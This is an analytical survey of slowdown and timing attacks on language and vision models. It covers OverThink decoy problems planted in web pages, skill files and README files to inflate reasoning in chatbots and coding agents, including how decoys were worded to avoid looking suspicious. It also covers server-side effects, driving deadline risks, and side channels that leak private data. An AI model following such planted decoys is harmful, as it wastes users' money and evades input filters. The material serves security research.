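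Counting hesitation words is meant to steer the search towards real overthinking rather than mere length. With a weight of 0.7 on length, the search reached an average of 18,315 tokens on competition mathematics, compared with 6,258 when it rewarded length alone. The paper concludes that a mixed score is consistently better, including for transferred problems. But when the two parts had equal weight, the transferred problems did worse than those from the length-only search on two of the three problem sets. With only ten problems per generation, chance may explain much of this.

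A problem about a train that ends with a question about apples has no sensible answer. The attacker has to be the person who sends it, because an ordinary user would notice at once if someone had scrambled their question.

### Extra work hidden in a web page

*OverThink* describes an attack that makes a model reason for longer than the user's question requires. Many chatbots and coding agents fetch web pages, documents or program files before they respond. An attacker who can edit one of these sources inserts a decoy, a self-contained problem that takes a lot of reasoning. The model solves the decoy, then gives a normal answer to the user's normal question. The attacker never contacts the service during the attack, and whoever runs or uses the application pays for the extra tokens.

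If q is the user's question, z is the original source and R(q, z) is the number of reasoning tokens, the attacker looks for an altered source z* that maximises the expected value of

R(q, z*),

on condition that the answer stays close to the one the model would have given anyway.

Problems that people find easier can make better decoys than harder ones. Across three models, Sudoku puzzles took an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923. Kumar and colleagues think long tasks with many small, checkable steps work best because the model may go back and try again after each check. For most experiments they chose Markov decision processes, problems about moving between states and collecting rewards, which require a lot of simple arithmetic.

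To improve a decoy, the method gives a language model a few of the best examples so far and has it write new ones. Each candidate is tested several times, and the logarithms of the token counts are averaged to reduce the effect of any unusually long run. For example, runs of 1,000 and 16,000 tokens average 8,500, but averaging their logarithms gives the equivalent of 4,000.

The surrounding text also has to give the model a reason to solve the decoy without mentioning it in the answer. In some early versions, the model's reasoning described the request as suspicious, and the model ignored the decoy. The successful versions made a trivial detail of the answer depend on the decoy's solution.

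The next table shows the average number of reasoning tokens when Kumar and colleagues put the same general-purpose decoy into every source. FreshQA contains factual questions with long web articles, and SQuAD contains questions about short passages.

| Model | FreshQA, ordinary | FreshQA, attacked | SQuAD, ordinary | SQuAD, attacked | Murder mysteries, ordinary | Murder mysteries, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
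| o1 | 570 | 7,150 | 160 | 7,440 | 1,300 | 7,710 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 | 3,190 | 220 | 4,450 | 380 | 710 |
| GPT-5 | 560 | 3,610 | 150 | 2,940 | 1,030 | 5,770 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 | 5,820 | 160 | 6,120 | 1,180 | 5,680 |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 | 1,710 | 140 | 2,870 | 670 | 1,810 |

The best-known result is a 46-fold increase for o1 on SQuAD. On the murder mysteries, the same attack on o1 gives a 6-fold increase. But the decoy added a similar number of tokens in both cases, about 7,300 on SQuAD and 6,400 on the murder mysteries. The factor is so large on SQuAD because o1 hardly needs to reason about those questions. The number of added tokens therefore describes this attack better than the amplification factor.

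Answers mostly stayed correct under the attack. o1 scored 91% on FreshQA without the attack and 95% with it, and its visible answers did not get longer. Claude 3.7 had the largest drop among the models in the table, from 80% to 66% on the murder mysteries. That is seven more wrong answers out of 50, so some of the drop could be chance.

A stronger decoy, optimised for the model and written to fit the article, raised GPT-5's reasoning on FreshQA to 15,500 tokens, 27.7 times the ordinary amount. It left accuracy at 86%, although some answers mentioned the decoy. Some services let users choose a lower reasoning effort. Doing so reduced o1's total under attack from 10,180 tokens to 4,940, but ordinary reasoning fell even more.

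Decoys also transfer well between models. One made for o1 increased DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 12-fold, slightly more than a decoy made for DeepSeek-R1 itself. Li and colleagues found that ThinkTrap's garbled prompts transferred poorly outside one training lineage. Decoys probably transfer better because any capable model can attempt a clearly stated problem, whereas the effect of a nonsense string depends on a particular model's quirks.

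Kumar and colleagues planted decoys for coding agents in program code, README files and skill files, which contain instructions for a type of task. All the programs the agents wrote still passed their tests. In the worst case, a skill file increased the reasoning of OpenCode, running the open model Kimi K2.6, from 722 tokens to 9,175, a factor of 12.7, although they report 17 in the abstract. Claude Code's reasoning increased at most 2.8-fold, and they judge it more robust, but its other output grew 4.2-fold in the same test. An agent can write a program to solve the decoy instead of reasoning about it, so a count of reasoning tokens misses part of the added computation.

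Pictures can contain decoys as well. Kumar and colleagues added irrelevant details, such as facts in another language or an unusual art style, to photographs of everyday objects. In a test with only 15 altered pictures, three models produced 1.5 to 2.7 times as much reasoning. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attack that places text in view of a robot's camera. Arbitrary text had no reliable effect, but text that seemed to call for careful reasoning did. Certain words in the first 32 tokens of output predicted a long response, so the search for effective text could drop weak candidates before the model finished responding. *CODE* (2026) describes a related attack that plants contradictory documents in the collection a chatbot searches.

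### What carries over from captioners

Captioners and reasoning models both learn from examples when to stop, and an outsider can find inputs that make either kind run longer. ThinkTrap's transfer results fit this well, since models trained on the same text shared the same weakness.

Decoys work differently from *NICGSlowDown*, which kept a captioner writing after any sensible caption would have ended. A reasoning model given a decoy stops when it has finished its work, so its stopping decision may be sound. Its mistake came earlier, when it treated text from a stranger's web page as part of its task, and training it to stop more reliably would not prevent that.

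The extra work is also harder to notice than in captioning, where attacks produced plainly wrong captions. Providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic hide the full reasoning from users, who see only a slow answer of the usual length. Decoys are hard to detect in the input too, because they are grammatical and contain no forbidden request. Kumar and colleagues tried three commercial and open filters, and none flagged the decoys.

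Length caps are much higher too. The captioners in *NICGSlowDown* stopped at 60 tokens, while Li and colleagues describe 32,768 as a common setting for modern language models. As with translations, useful lengths vary too much for a low cap. Qwen3-Thinking's longest response to an ordinary competition problem had 9,016 tokens. A cap just high enough for that response still allows the response to a simple arithmetic problem to reach 14 times its usual 634 tokens. How much such outputs harm other users also depends on the server. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* that attacks on output length are largely ineffective against modern serving systems.

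### Older and newer models

Much of the evidence comes from models that were no longer current by late 2026. The over-generation benchmark covers only small open models without reasoning tokens. ThinkTrap's tests date from mid-2025, and the genetic search, although published in 2026, used models from 2025. The nine-model comparison in *OverThink*, which includes the 46-fold increase, covers no models newer than GPT-5 and its contemporaries.

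A later version of *OverThink* adds tests of more recent systems. In one test, the skill-file attack increased reasoning 4.3-fold on OpenAI's coding agent with GPT-5.4 and 12.7-fold on Kimi K2.6. Altered pictures increased it 1.5-fold on Claude Sonnet 5. These factors are mostly lower than the older ones, but the attacks and tasks differ, so the lower factors don't show that models have become more resistant.

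Kumar and colleagues argue that newer models are more vulnerable. Under attack, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, wrote 3,900 tokens and Claude 3.7 wrote 1,710, a ratio of 2.3. Amplification compares one model's output with and without the attack, whereas this ratio compares two models under attack. A newer model that reasoned longer about everything would give the same ratio. For OpenAI's models, token counts without the attack are also available, and amplification shows no consistent trend. From o3-mini to GPT-5, it rose from about 4 to 6 on FreshQA and fell from 35 to 20 on SQuAD.

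## When one slow request harms other users or misses a deadline

The third premise is that a slow request harms someone other than the sender. On a shared server, other customers may have to wait, or the provider may have to pay for the extra computation. A robot or a car may not share its model with other users, but people nearby depend on the model to respond in time.

### Fixed and continuous batches

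A server runs the model on several requests at once, so that each step produces one token for every request in the batch. Suppose 15 requests in a batch need 20 steps each and a sixteenth needs 300. With fixed batching, the server starts all 16 together and keeps them all in the batch until the last one finishes. The 15 short requests therefore take 300 steps instead of 20, and the batch uses only 600 of its 16 × 300 = 4,800 token slots.

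Continuous batching lets requests join and leave the batch after every step. The server returns the 15 short answers after step 20 and gives their places to waiting requests. Over the remaining 280 steps, those places can serve another 15 × 280 / 20 = 210 ordinary requests. No other request has to wait for the long one to finish, although it still occupies one place for 300 steps, enough time for 15 ordinary requests.

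In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang and colleagues express this protection as a bound. If a batch has B places, one malicious request delays another customer's first token by an average of at most

T_read / B,

where T_read is the time the server needs to read the malicious prompt. With 16 places and a reading time of 100 milliseconds, the delay is at most 6.25 milliseconds, however long the output.

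This bound assumes that the server has free memory and free places, and a steady stream of long requests uses up both. To hold all 16 places, an attacker must send 16 requests every 20 steps if outputs have ordinary length, but only 16 every 300 steps if each output takes 300 steps. Even with continuous batching, long outputs therefore let the attacker keep the batch full with one-fifteenth as many requests.

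### Memory and bandwidth remain shared

In a Transformer, each layer computes a key and a value for every token, both of which are lists of numbers. To produce the next token, the layer compares a third list, the query, with all the earlier keys, and uses the results to decide how much weight each value gets. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the server stores them in the KV cache instead of computing them again at every step. For a request with L tokens of input and output, the cache takes up

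2 × L × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number.

Heads are parallel copies of the attention calculation within a layer. A model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number needs 131,072 bytes per token to store the keys and values. A request with 8,000 tokens therefore occupies about a gigabyte, and normally holds that memory until the output ends.

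The requests also share memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read from memory. Each step reads the stored keys and values of every running request, so it takes roughly

b + (data read) / (memory bandwidth),

where b is the time for work that doesn't depend on the cache. If the running requests have 100,000 tokens between them, the model in the example reads 13 gigabytes per step. At 1,000 gigabytes per second this takes 13 milliseconds, and every customer in the batch waits for it, even if most of the tokens belong to one request.

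The delay is much greater when the cache runs out of memory. vLLM, a widely used serving program, admits requests in order of arrival by default, so a short request can get stuck behind a long one that doesn't fit in memory, even if the short one would fit. vLLM may also evict a running request and repeat its computation later. The customer sees a long wait before the first word or a pause in the middle of the answer.

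### What length attacks did to other customers

Wang and colleagues first tested LoopLLM, an attack that makes a model repeat itself, on Qwen3-8B with one GPU and a batch size of 16. Even when 50% to 75% of the requests were malicious, other users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token. Each later token took about 5 milliseconds longer, or roughly 7%, because the requests shared bandwidth. They conclude that attacks on output length mostly slow the attacker's own requests.

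Their main results contradict such a broad conclusion. The table shows other customers' average wait, in seconds, for a first token under three attacks that lengthen outputs regardless of the server's state. Engorgio suppresses the end token, and ExtendAttack makes the model do a lot of tedious decoding before it answers.

| Serving program and model | No attack | Engorgio | LoopLLM | ExtendAttack |
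|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.80 | 0.85 |
| vLLM, Gemma3-12B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 3.46 | 10.55 |
| vLLM, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.07 | 13.29 |
| SGLang, Qwen3-8B | not given | 0.09 | 12.65 | 6.74 |
| SGLang, Gemma3-12B | not given | 201.03 | 267.30 | 174.79 |
| SGLang, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | not given | 0.10 | 1.97 | 57.53 |

On Gemma3, ExtendAttack raised the average wait 81-fold, from 0.13 to 10.55 seconds. LoopLLM raised it 12-fold on Qwen3-8B, although it had caused an increase of at most 5.7% on the same model in the earlier test.

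The difference probably comes from how full the memory was. In another of their measurements, 16 simultaneous requests filled at most 9.13% of the cache, so the earlier test may never have come close to filling it. In the main vLLM tests, LoopLLM and ExtendAttack caused between 89 and 3,414 evictions per run. Engorgio caused none, and other customers waited about as long as usual. Long outputs therefore seem to do little harm to other customers until memory is full, and then a great deal.

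A few customers may bear most of the delay. When LoopLLM attacked the DeepSeek model on vLLM, the average wait was 1.07 seconds, but about 99% of requests waited no more than 0.56 seconds, so the remaining 1% must have waited more than 50 seconds on average.

SGLang, another serving program, did worse in several of these tests. It reserves memory for the tokens a request may still produce, so it can stop admitting requests before the memory is full. The paper doesn't report how long requests waited on SGLang when there was no attack. But two of the waits under Engorgio were about a tenth of a second, so the 267-second wait under LoopLLM is very unlikely to be normal.

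An attacker can do even more harm by deliberately exhausting the shared memory. On vLLM, an attack designed to do this raised the average wait on Gemma3 to 98 seconds, over 700 times the usual wait, and cost slightly less than LoopLLM or ExtendAttack.

These results come from small installations with default settings, and the researchers attacked no live service. When they spread the model over eight GPUs, an attack of the same strength no longer delayed other customers. The wait for a first token also did not increase with Llama-3.1-8B, which had a limit of 8,192 tokens and tended to stop early. Its later tokens took 78% longer under LoopLLM, although the researchers call the slowdown in later tokens minimal.

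How much an attack delays others also depends on how busy the server already is. In a simple model of a queue, with one server and random arrivals and running times, a request spends an average of

s / (1 − u)

waiting and running, where s is the average running time and u is the share of time the server is busy. If s is 1 second, the total is 2.5 seconds at 60% load and 10 seconds at 90%. Raising the load by half therefore quadruples the delay. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* cites a measured case, an attack called GateDrain that raised the demand on a cloud service by a factor of only 2.16. Near full capacity, the 99th percentile of other customers' response times rose by a factor of 2.26 to 12.8, depending on the pattern of arrivals.

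### Who pays for the extra tokens

Under per-token billing, the sender pays for a long output. Wang and colleagues assume a price of $1.50 per million output tokens, so 8,000 tokens cost 1.2 cents. If that price covers the provider's costs, the provider loses no money and may profit. But in the test on Gemma3 with vLLM, 68 cents' worth of ExtendAttack requests made other customers wait 10.55 seconds on average. The third premise can therefore be true for other customers' time even when it is false for the provider's money.

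Per-token billing also doesn't protect developers who offer a free chatbot that runs on someone else's model. A visitor can send any number of slow requests for free, and the developer has to pay for them.

Extra tokens cost a flat-rate subscriber nothing up to the usage limit. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and the provider pays $1.50 to serve a million output tokens. The provider then loses money on anyone who uses more than 13.3 million tokens in a month. Reaching that total takes about 890 requests a day with 500-token outputs, but only about 56 with 8,000-token outputs, which one person could easily send by hand. A subscriber with a lot of legitimate work could cause the same loss, so the provider needs a usage limit in any case.

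An attacker who plants decoys in web pages, as in OverThink, pays the model's provider nothing. The reader pays for the extra tokens if billed per token, or the provider does if the reader has a subscription. The decoy that added about 7,300 reasoning tokens to o1's answers would add 1.1 cents to the cost of each question at $1.50 per million tokens. Few readers would notice that, but 100,000 such questions would cost about $1,100 extra in total. The attacker gains nothing directly, which may limit how many people try it.

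### When a slower model misses a deadline

On a single device, a slow model may hold up only part of the system. Suppose an attack slows one stage of a system that normally responds in time T. If that stage normally takes a share f of the time, and the attack makes it take a times as long, the new response time is

T × (1 − f + f × a).

The system misses its deadline only if this exceeds the time allowed.

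*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* describes SlowTrack, an attack on the part of a driving system that tracks objects from one camera frame to the next. The attack made tracking take 453.8 times as long and the whole pipeline 28.4 times as long. If it didn't affect the other stages, the formula implies that tracking normally took about 6% of the pipeline's running time. In driving simulations, the crash rate was about 95%, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks. The crash rate is stronger evidence than a latency figure alone, because the simulation includes what the car does next. But according to the survey, the evidence that the attack works on real objects is preliminary.

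SlowTrack adds false objects for the system to track, whereas attacks on captioners and chatbots add output tokens. The consequences of a late answer may still be similar, and several experiments have measured them without an attacker. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) added a fixed delay to a driving model. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the car completed at least 91.65% of routes and collided on 0% to 25%. At 200 milliseconds, it completed at most 8.35% and collided on 83% to 100%. Performance dropped sharply at around 150 milliseconds. The percentages are close to multiples of one-twelfth, so each configuration may have had only twelve runs, but the drop is far too large to be chance.

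For a self-driving car, a late command can be more dangerous than an outdated camera image. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested driving models in closed-loop simulation, where each command affects the model's next input. If a new plan was late, the car repeated its last command. With a deadline of 500 milliseconds, the model SimLingo collided on 80% to 90% of routes. In a separate test, the camera image froze in bursts of up to 1 or 3 seconds while the model kept planning with current speed and position, and collisions stayed close to their usual rate.

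In the same study, vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements, and similar large models took between 0.49 and 4.1 seconds per frame, while traditional driving software took 63 to 85 milliseconds. One of the large models, ORION, needed 1.02 seconds, missed every deadline and never left its starting point. The greater risk is to a system that normally meets its deadline with little time to spare, because an attacker can't do much more harm to one that is already too slow to use.

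Delay can also make a warning arrive too late. *LAVQA* (2025) studied cars that share decisions with a person. In one scenario, where the car had to decide whether to turn right, a latency of 100 milliseconds delayed the recognition of high risk by 0.29 seconds, and 200 milliseconds delayed it by 0.75 seconds. At 300 milliseconds or more, the system detected rising risk but didn't classify it as high before the collision.

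In *DrivingBench* (2026), general-purpose vision-language models drove a real Toyota Corolla at low speed among traffic cones. Each command had a time limit, after which the car began to brake, but the car could keep rolling while the model was generating its next command. In one attempt, Grok sent its last command 17 seconds after the last frame it had received, and the car rolled 7.4 metres in the meantime. Anthropic's Fable once acted on a frame that was 55 seconds old, but the car had almost stopped and moved only 2.1 metres. The danger therefore depends more on how far the car travels during a delay than on how long the delay lasts. Stopping the car whenever an answer is late avoids most of that danger but makes the drive take longer.

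### Measured delays and conjectured accidents

Those driving tests had no attacker, so they don't show that an outsider can cause the delay. For robots and cars that use vision-language models, the most direct evidence comes from *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*. The researchers added text to 3,000 road photographs and asked three models for a one-sentence driving decision. Each of the four texts they selected slowed all three models, by a factor of up to 6.96. Printed text in front of a real camera caused delays of up to 4.74 times the ordinary response time.

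The paper warns of safety problems, but the main experiment measured only how long the models took to respond to photographs on data-centre GPUs. An attempt counted as a success if the response was slow enough, whether or not the driving decision changed. During the search for effective texts, some responses took more than 80 seconds, and the first 32 tokens alone took 2.5 to 3 seconds. A model that slow couldn't steer a car in traffic even without an attack. A robot might still use it for decisions that can wait, such as which task to do next, but there a delay would slow the robot's work instead of causing a collision.

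An attack can also stop a robot without slowing its model. *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) altered images so that vision-language-action models ignored later instructions and did nothing. The attack succeeded in 76.2% of attempts on average. A robot that freezes when it should intervene can be as dangerous as one that responds late. But the model may have produced its output on time, so this result isn't evidence for slowdown attacks.

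The risk for a captioner that describes the street to a blind pedestrian is easier to estimate than to test. The attack in *NICGSlowDown* lengthened captions from about 10 tokens to the cap of 60 and roughly tripled latency on an ordinary processor. If a caption normally takes half a second to generate, the attack adds 1 second, and a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 1.4 metres in that time. Reading the caption aloud takes much longer. At 150 words per minute, 10 words take 4 seconds and 60 take 24, during which the pedestrian walks about 34 metres. A long caption could therefore do more harm by delaying the next warning than by taking longer to generate. The app could avoid most of this delay by interrupting an old caption when the scene changes.

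That harm is still conjecture. *NICGSlowDown* altered digital pictures, but someone who wanted to endanger a pedestrian would have to alter what the camera captures. The pedestrian might also stop relying on the app after hearing a nonsensical caption.

Documented cases of slowdown attacks causing outages or accidents outside experiments are hard to find. Researchers have slowed down live commercial services, as Shumailov and colleagues did with Azure's translator, but they measured the delay to their own requests. Zhang and colleagues cite one real disruption, at the launch of DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, when heavy traffic and reasoning that took more computation than expected exhausted the available capacity. It involved no attacker, and their source is a post on the website of Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Even if the account is accurate, it shows only that reasoning models can overload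 a service when many people use them at once.

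## What running time reveals about private data

Variable running time can also leak private data through a timing channel, even if encryption hides the input and nobody has to wait longer. *Timing Channels in Adaptive Neural Networks* (Akinsanya and Brennan, 2024) gives a general definition, under which a timing channel exists if an observer can use response times to separate at least two groups of inputs that don't overlap.

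The leak matters only if inputs with different running times also differ in something private. If a network has three exits, an observer can sort photographs of moles into three groups by response time, but if every group has the same mix of benign and malignant moles, the observer learns nothing about the diagnosis.

Timing channels and slowdown attacks have the same cause, which is that running time depends on the input. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* calls the timing leak the mirror image of a latency attack. With a timing channel, the victim chooses the input and the attacker only watches. The size of the slowdown an attacker could cause is therefore a poor guide to how much private data running time reveals. Even a 2% difference can reveal a diagnosis if it is consistent, but a huge slowdown reveals nothing about ordinary users if it occurs only on inputs that nobody normally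 sends.

### Skin moles, faces and early exits

Akinsanya and Brennan tested six image classifiers. Branchy-AlexNet and the Shallow-Deep Network have early exits, RANet and MSDNet pass harder images to further stages, and BlockDrop and SkipNet skip blocks of layers. The attacker is another customer of the same service, on the same network as the victim. The attacker knows when the victim sends an image but nothing about the model's design.

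The attacker first sends labelled images and records the response times, then trains a small neural network to predict the private attribute from the time alone. Akinsanya and Brennan also clustered the times and measured the accuracy in each cluster, because a timing channel can reveal a lot about some inputs and nothing about others. The table shows one of the stronger results for each classifier on a local network.

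| Classifier | Private attribute | Guessing | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, most revealing cluster | Share of images in that cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branchy-AlexNet | Benign or malignant mole | 50% | 70.4% | 82.6% | 27.3% |
| RANet | Benign or malignant mole | 50% | 72.3% | 95.1% | 23.4% |
| MSDNet | Benign or malignant mole | 50% | 68.1% | 89.3% | 20.8% |
| Shallow-Deep Network | Age group, out of three | 33.3% | 43.2% | 94.3% | 5.4% |
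| SkipNet | Type of object, out of ten | 10% | 17.6% | 61.0% | 1.7% |
| BlockDrop | Type of object, out of ten | 10% | 25.9% | 98.9% | 4.8% |

With three ordinary classifiers, which run every layer on every image, accuracy on the moles was 47% to 50%, no better than guessing. This is good evidence that the leak comes from the adaptive computation.

The early classifiers in these networks recognised benign moles more easily than malignant ones, so a fast answer usually meant a benign mole. But half of the test images were malignant, which might make the leak look more useful than it would be in practice. If only 5% of the moles sent to a real service were malignant, then with RANet's figures a fast answer would lower the chance of malignancy from 5% to about 0.3%, and any slower answer would raise it only to about 8.5%. An observer could almost rule out cancer for many patients but couldn't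 identify those who have it.

A stricter exit threshold makes the fastest cluster purer but smaller. With RANet's strictest setting, the attacker was 100% accurate on the fastest cluster, but it contained only 0.5% of images. With the loosest setting, it contained half of the images and the attacker was 65% accurate. The loosest setting also cut the test's running time from 49 to 37.9 seconds and lowered RANet's own accuracy from 87.0% to 84.1%.

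Akinsanya and Brennan ran two case studies over the public internet, with a server in South Carolina and a client about 700 miles away in New Jersey. They built two fictitious services, a health company that assesses moles and a recruitment service that estimates applicants' ages. In the mole study, RANet's most revealing cluster gave 86.5% accuracy and contained 23.5% of images. In the age study, the Shallow-Deep Network's most revealing cluster gave higher accuracy, 92.9%, but contained only 3.5% of images.

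The distance therefore weakened the leak without removing it. However, the researchers averaged ten measurements of each image to reduce network noise. An eavesdropper normally sees a request only once, so a real attack could be less accurate. The attack also assumes that the server handles requests one at a time, but a busy server would usually process several together.

### Inferring a language from the length of a reply

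A chatbot or translator usually streams its answer, sending each piece of text as soon as it is ready. *Mirage* (2026) writes the total time a user sees for N output tokens as

time to first token + gap before token 2 + … + gap before token N.

An observer can use the total time, the separate gaps or the wait for the first token.

Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, used the total to infer which language a person was translating into. A tokeniser that has long pieces for English words may have to split Korean text into much shorter ones, so Korean needs more tokens for the same amount of text. The attacker calculates two numbers for each translation:

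token density = bytes of output / number of output tokens

length ratio = bytes of output / bytes of input.

Encryption hides a reply's text but not its approximate length in bytes. In local tests, generation time was almost exactly proportional to the number of tokens, so the attacker can estimate the token count from the response time. If two 120-byte replies from the same server take 3 and 6 seconds, the second has about twice as many tokens and therefore about half as many bytes per token.

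To build a profile of each language, the attacker has the service translate 1,000 known sentences into it. In a test with the server in Oregon and the client in Ohio, the average precision (the share of guesses that were right) was 83.2% for the translator Tower, 75.8% for M2M100 and 81.3% for MBart50. Random guessing would be right about 11% of the time for Tower, which was tested on nine languages, and 8% for the other two, which were tested on twelve. Using the exact token count instead of the response time gave nearly the same results.

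These figures depend on watching 50 requests from one user, all for the same language. With exact token counts and a single request, the attack on Tower succeeded 48.0% of the time. In the remote test on Tower, the attack always identified Chinese, Russian and Korean, but its precision for Spanish was 51.8%. The length ratio alone gave about 70% on Tower, so part of the leak doesn't involve time.

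The other task was classification, in which Zhang and colleagues asked language models to choose one of two labels for a text and explain the choice. Explanations for one label are often longer, so the response time gives a clue to the label. On twelve such tasks, an attacker could infer the label from Gemma2-9B's token counts with 63% to 67% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose to about 79% when the operator's prompt contained examples in which the same label had longer explanations. Operators can avoid that extra leakage by making the example explanations equally long.

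The researchers also timed GPT-4o over the internet, using prompts with such uneven examples, and inferred the label with 74.7% accuracy. The correlation between time and token count was only 0.37 on this service. To correct for changes in server load, the attacker sent test requests every minute to estimate the current speed.

### Fast tokens and slow tokens

*Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) shows that the time between tokens can reveal information about the text a model is writing. With speculative decoding, predictable text arrives faster because the large model accepts more of the small model's drafts, so the timing depends on the text.

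Carlini and Nasr could tell medical questions from programming questions on open-source systems with 89.5% to 99.8% accuracy after several rounds of conversation. They then tested OpenAI's GPT-4, whose June 2023 version took equally long for easy and hard requests. The preview of GPT-4 Turbo was 10% faster on easy requests than on hard ones, and the April 2024 release was twice as fast. Their attack succeeded more often with each release, so the optimisation that saved time on easy requests seems to have strengthened the timing channel in these models.

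A classifier that used the sizes as well as the times of packets (blocks of data sent over the network) distinguished medical from programming questions on the ChatGPT website with 79% accuracy for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o. It picked the right language out of ten about 49% of the time. Such classifiers can go out of date. One trained on GPT-3.5's timing worked well for weeks, but its accuracy fell to chance about a month later, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model.

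An attacker who can add text to the victim's prompt may learn much more. Suppose the prompt contains a secret number, and the attacker's software adds a yes-or-no question about its first digit. Carlini and Nasr used a language model to rephrase the question until the small draft model always output "no", while the large model was usually right. The next token then comes quickly if the true answer is "no", because the large model accepts the draft, and late if it is "yes", because the large model rejects it. Timing revealed the answer in 56.2% of cases before the rephrasing and 97.2% after.

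The attacker repeats this for each digit without ever seeing a reply. The leak is serious, but the attacker must be able to make the victim's software send the secret repeatedly with different questions. Carlini and Nasr demonstrated the attack only on open-source models.

### Speculative decoding and packet sizes

*When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) found that speculative decoding leaks more information through packet sizes than through timing. If the server sends all the tokens accepted in one round together, a larger packet means the large model accepted more of the draft. The sequence of packet sizes forms a fingerprint of the reply.

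They imagined a medical chatbot that answers 50 known questions, and trained a classifier to recognise each question from the packet sizes. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. The table shows the classifier's accuracy at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words.

| Speculative decoding method | Accuracy, temperature 0.3 | Accuracy, temperature 1.0 |
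|---|---|---|
| REST | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE, on a remote vLLM server | 77.6% | 24.0% |

When patients rephrased the questions, the best results for the first three methods fell to between 18.8% and 40%. The rephrased test is probably closer to real use, since an attacker will rarely know a patient's exact words.

On the remote server, packet times alone gave at most 14.4% accuracy, or 6.4% with simulated heavy load, so most of this leak isn't strictly a timing channel. But it has the same cause, because the content of the reply determines how many tokens each round yields.

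REST has a further weakness because it takes its drafts from a store of existing text. A user who receives several tokens at once can infer that those tokens are a sequence in the store. Wei and colleagues extracted about 200,000 different sequences in three hours from a store of 120,000 conversations. If an operator filled such a store with customers' conversations, other users could recover parts of them.

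### Encrypted chats in 2025 and 2026

In an earlier attack, Weiss and colleagues worked out the length of each token from packet sizes. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), they reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%. Cloudflare, whose network carries some AI services, responded by adding a random amount of padding to each streamed token. *Detecting Shadow AI* also cites newer work that identifies, with 97.7% balanced accuracy, which model produced encrypted traffic. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) reports that the type of question affects the gaps between packets even for a single model.

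In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested 28 commercial models. They trained classifiers to pick out questions about whether money laundering is legal from thousands of unrelated ones. For 17 models, the best classifier scored over 98% on a measure that accounts for both missed questions and false alarms. Guessing would score about 50%.

Packet sizes usually revealed more than packet times. With one type of classifier, scores across the 28 models averaged 89% from sizes alone and 71% from times alone. Times can reveal more when a provider sends many tokens per packet. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent about 18 tokens per packet, another classifier scored 83.4% from times and 78.5% from sizes.

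The paper's most alarming claim is that an observer could catch 5% to 20% of such conversations with no false alarms, even when each is mixed in with 10,000 others. The evidence for this is weak. In several of the results, precision drops straight from 100% to 10.5%, as it would after a single false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated questions. Even if there were no false alarms among 2,300 questions, the true rate of false alarms could still be 1 in 800. At that rate, the observer would get about 13 false alarms per 10,000 conversations and would usually miss the real one. Microsoft's announcement of the attack, *Whisper Leak* (2025), also cautions that these precision figures are projections from limited data.

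McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure service then added a field of random text of varying length to their streamed responses, which hides packet sizes but doesn't change the timing. Mistral added a similar parameter, and xAI also deployed a protection. Microsoft considers the attack no longer a practical risk on Azure. But the padding lowered the attack's score on Azure's GPT-4o mini only from 97.5% to 92.9%. In the main experiment, the same type of classifier had scored 91.3% on that service without padding.

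The wait for the first token can also leak data when customers share a cache. As McDonald and Bar Or explain, a prompt gets a faster response if the server has recently processed the same opening text. An attacker can therefore send guesses and see which ones get fast responses. *Mirage* proposes a defence that isolates parts of the cache. Isolation reduces the savings from sharing, because the server has to process the same text more than once.

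### What it costs to hide the time

Running every layer on every input and continuing every reply to the length cap would close the timing channel, but it would give up all the savings from stopping early. It would also remove amplification, because an ordinary input would take as much computation as the worst one.

A server can instead stop computing early and hold the answer until a fixed time. The user waits as long as the slowest input would take, but the processor can work on other requests in the meantime, so the operator keeps most of the savings in energy and hardware.

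The wait is tolerable only if running times don't vary much. Zhang and colleagues estimate that delaying every translation to match the slowest language would increase average latency by about 13% on M2M100 and MBart50 and by 93% on Tower, which needs about twice as many tokens for Korean as for other languages. This defense would also require padding the text itself, by 67% on Tower and 108% on the other two. If a chatbot with a cap of 4,096 tokens delayed every reply to match the longest possible one, a 400-token reply would take about ten times as long.

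A compromise is to release answers only at preset times, such as 1, 2, 4 or 8 seconds after the request. The timing of each answer then reveals at most which of the four times applied, and an answer that takes more than half a second to compute reaches the user in less than twice its computing time. Random delays are weaker because an observer can average them out, and averaging a hundred observations of the same kind of request reduces the random variation to a tenth.

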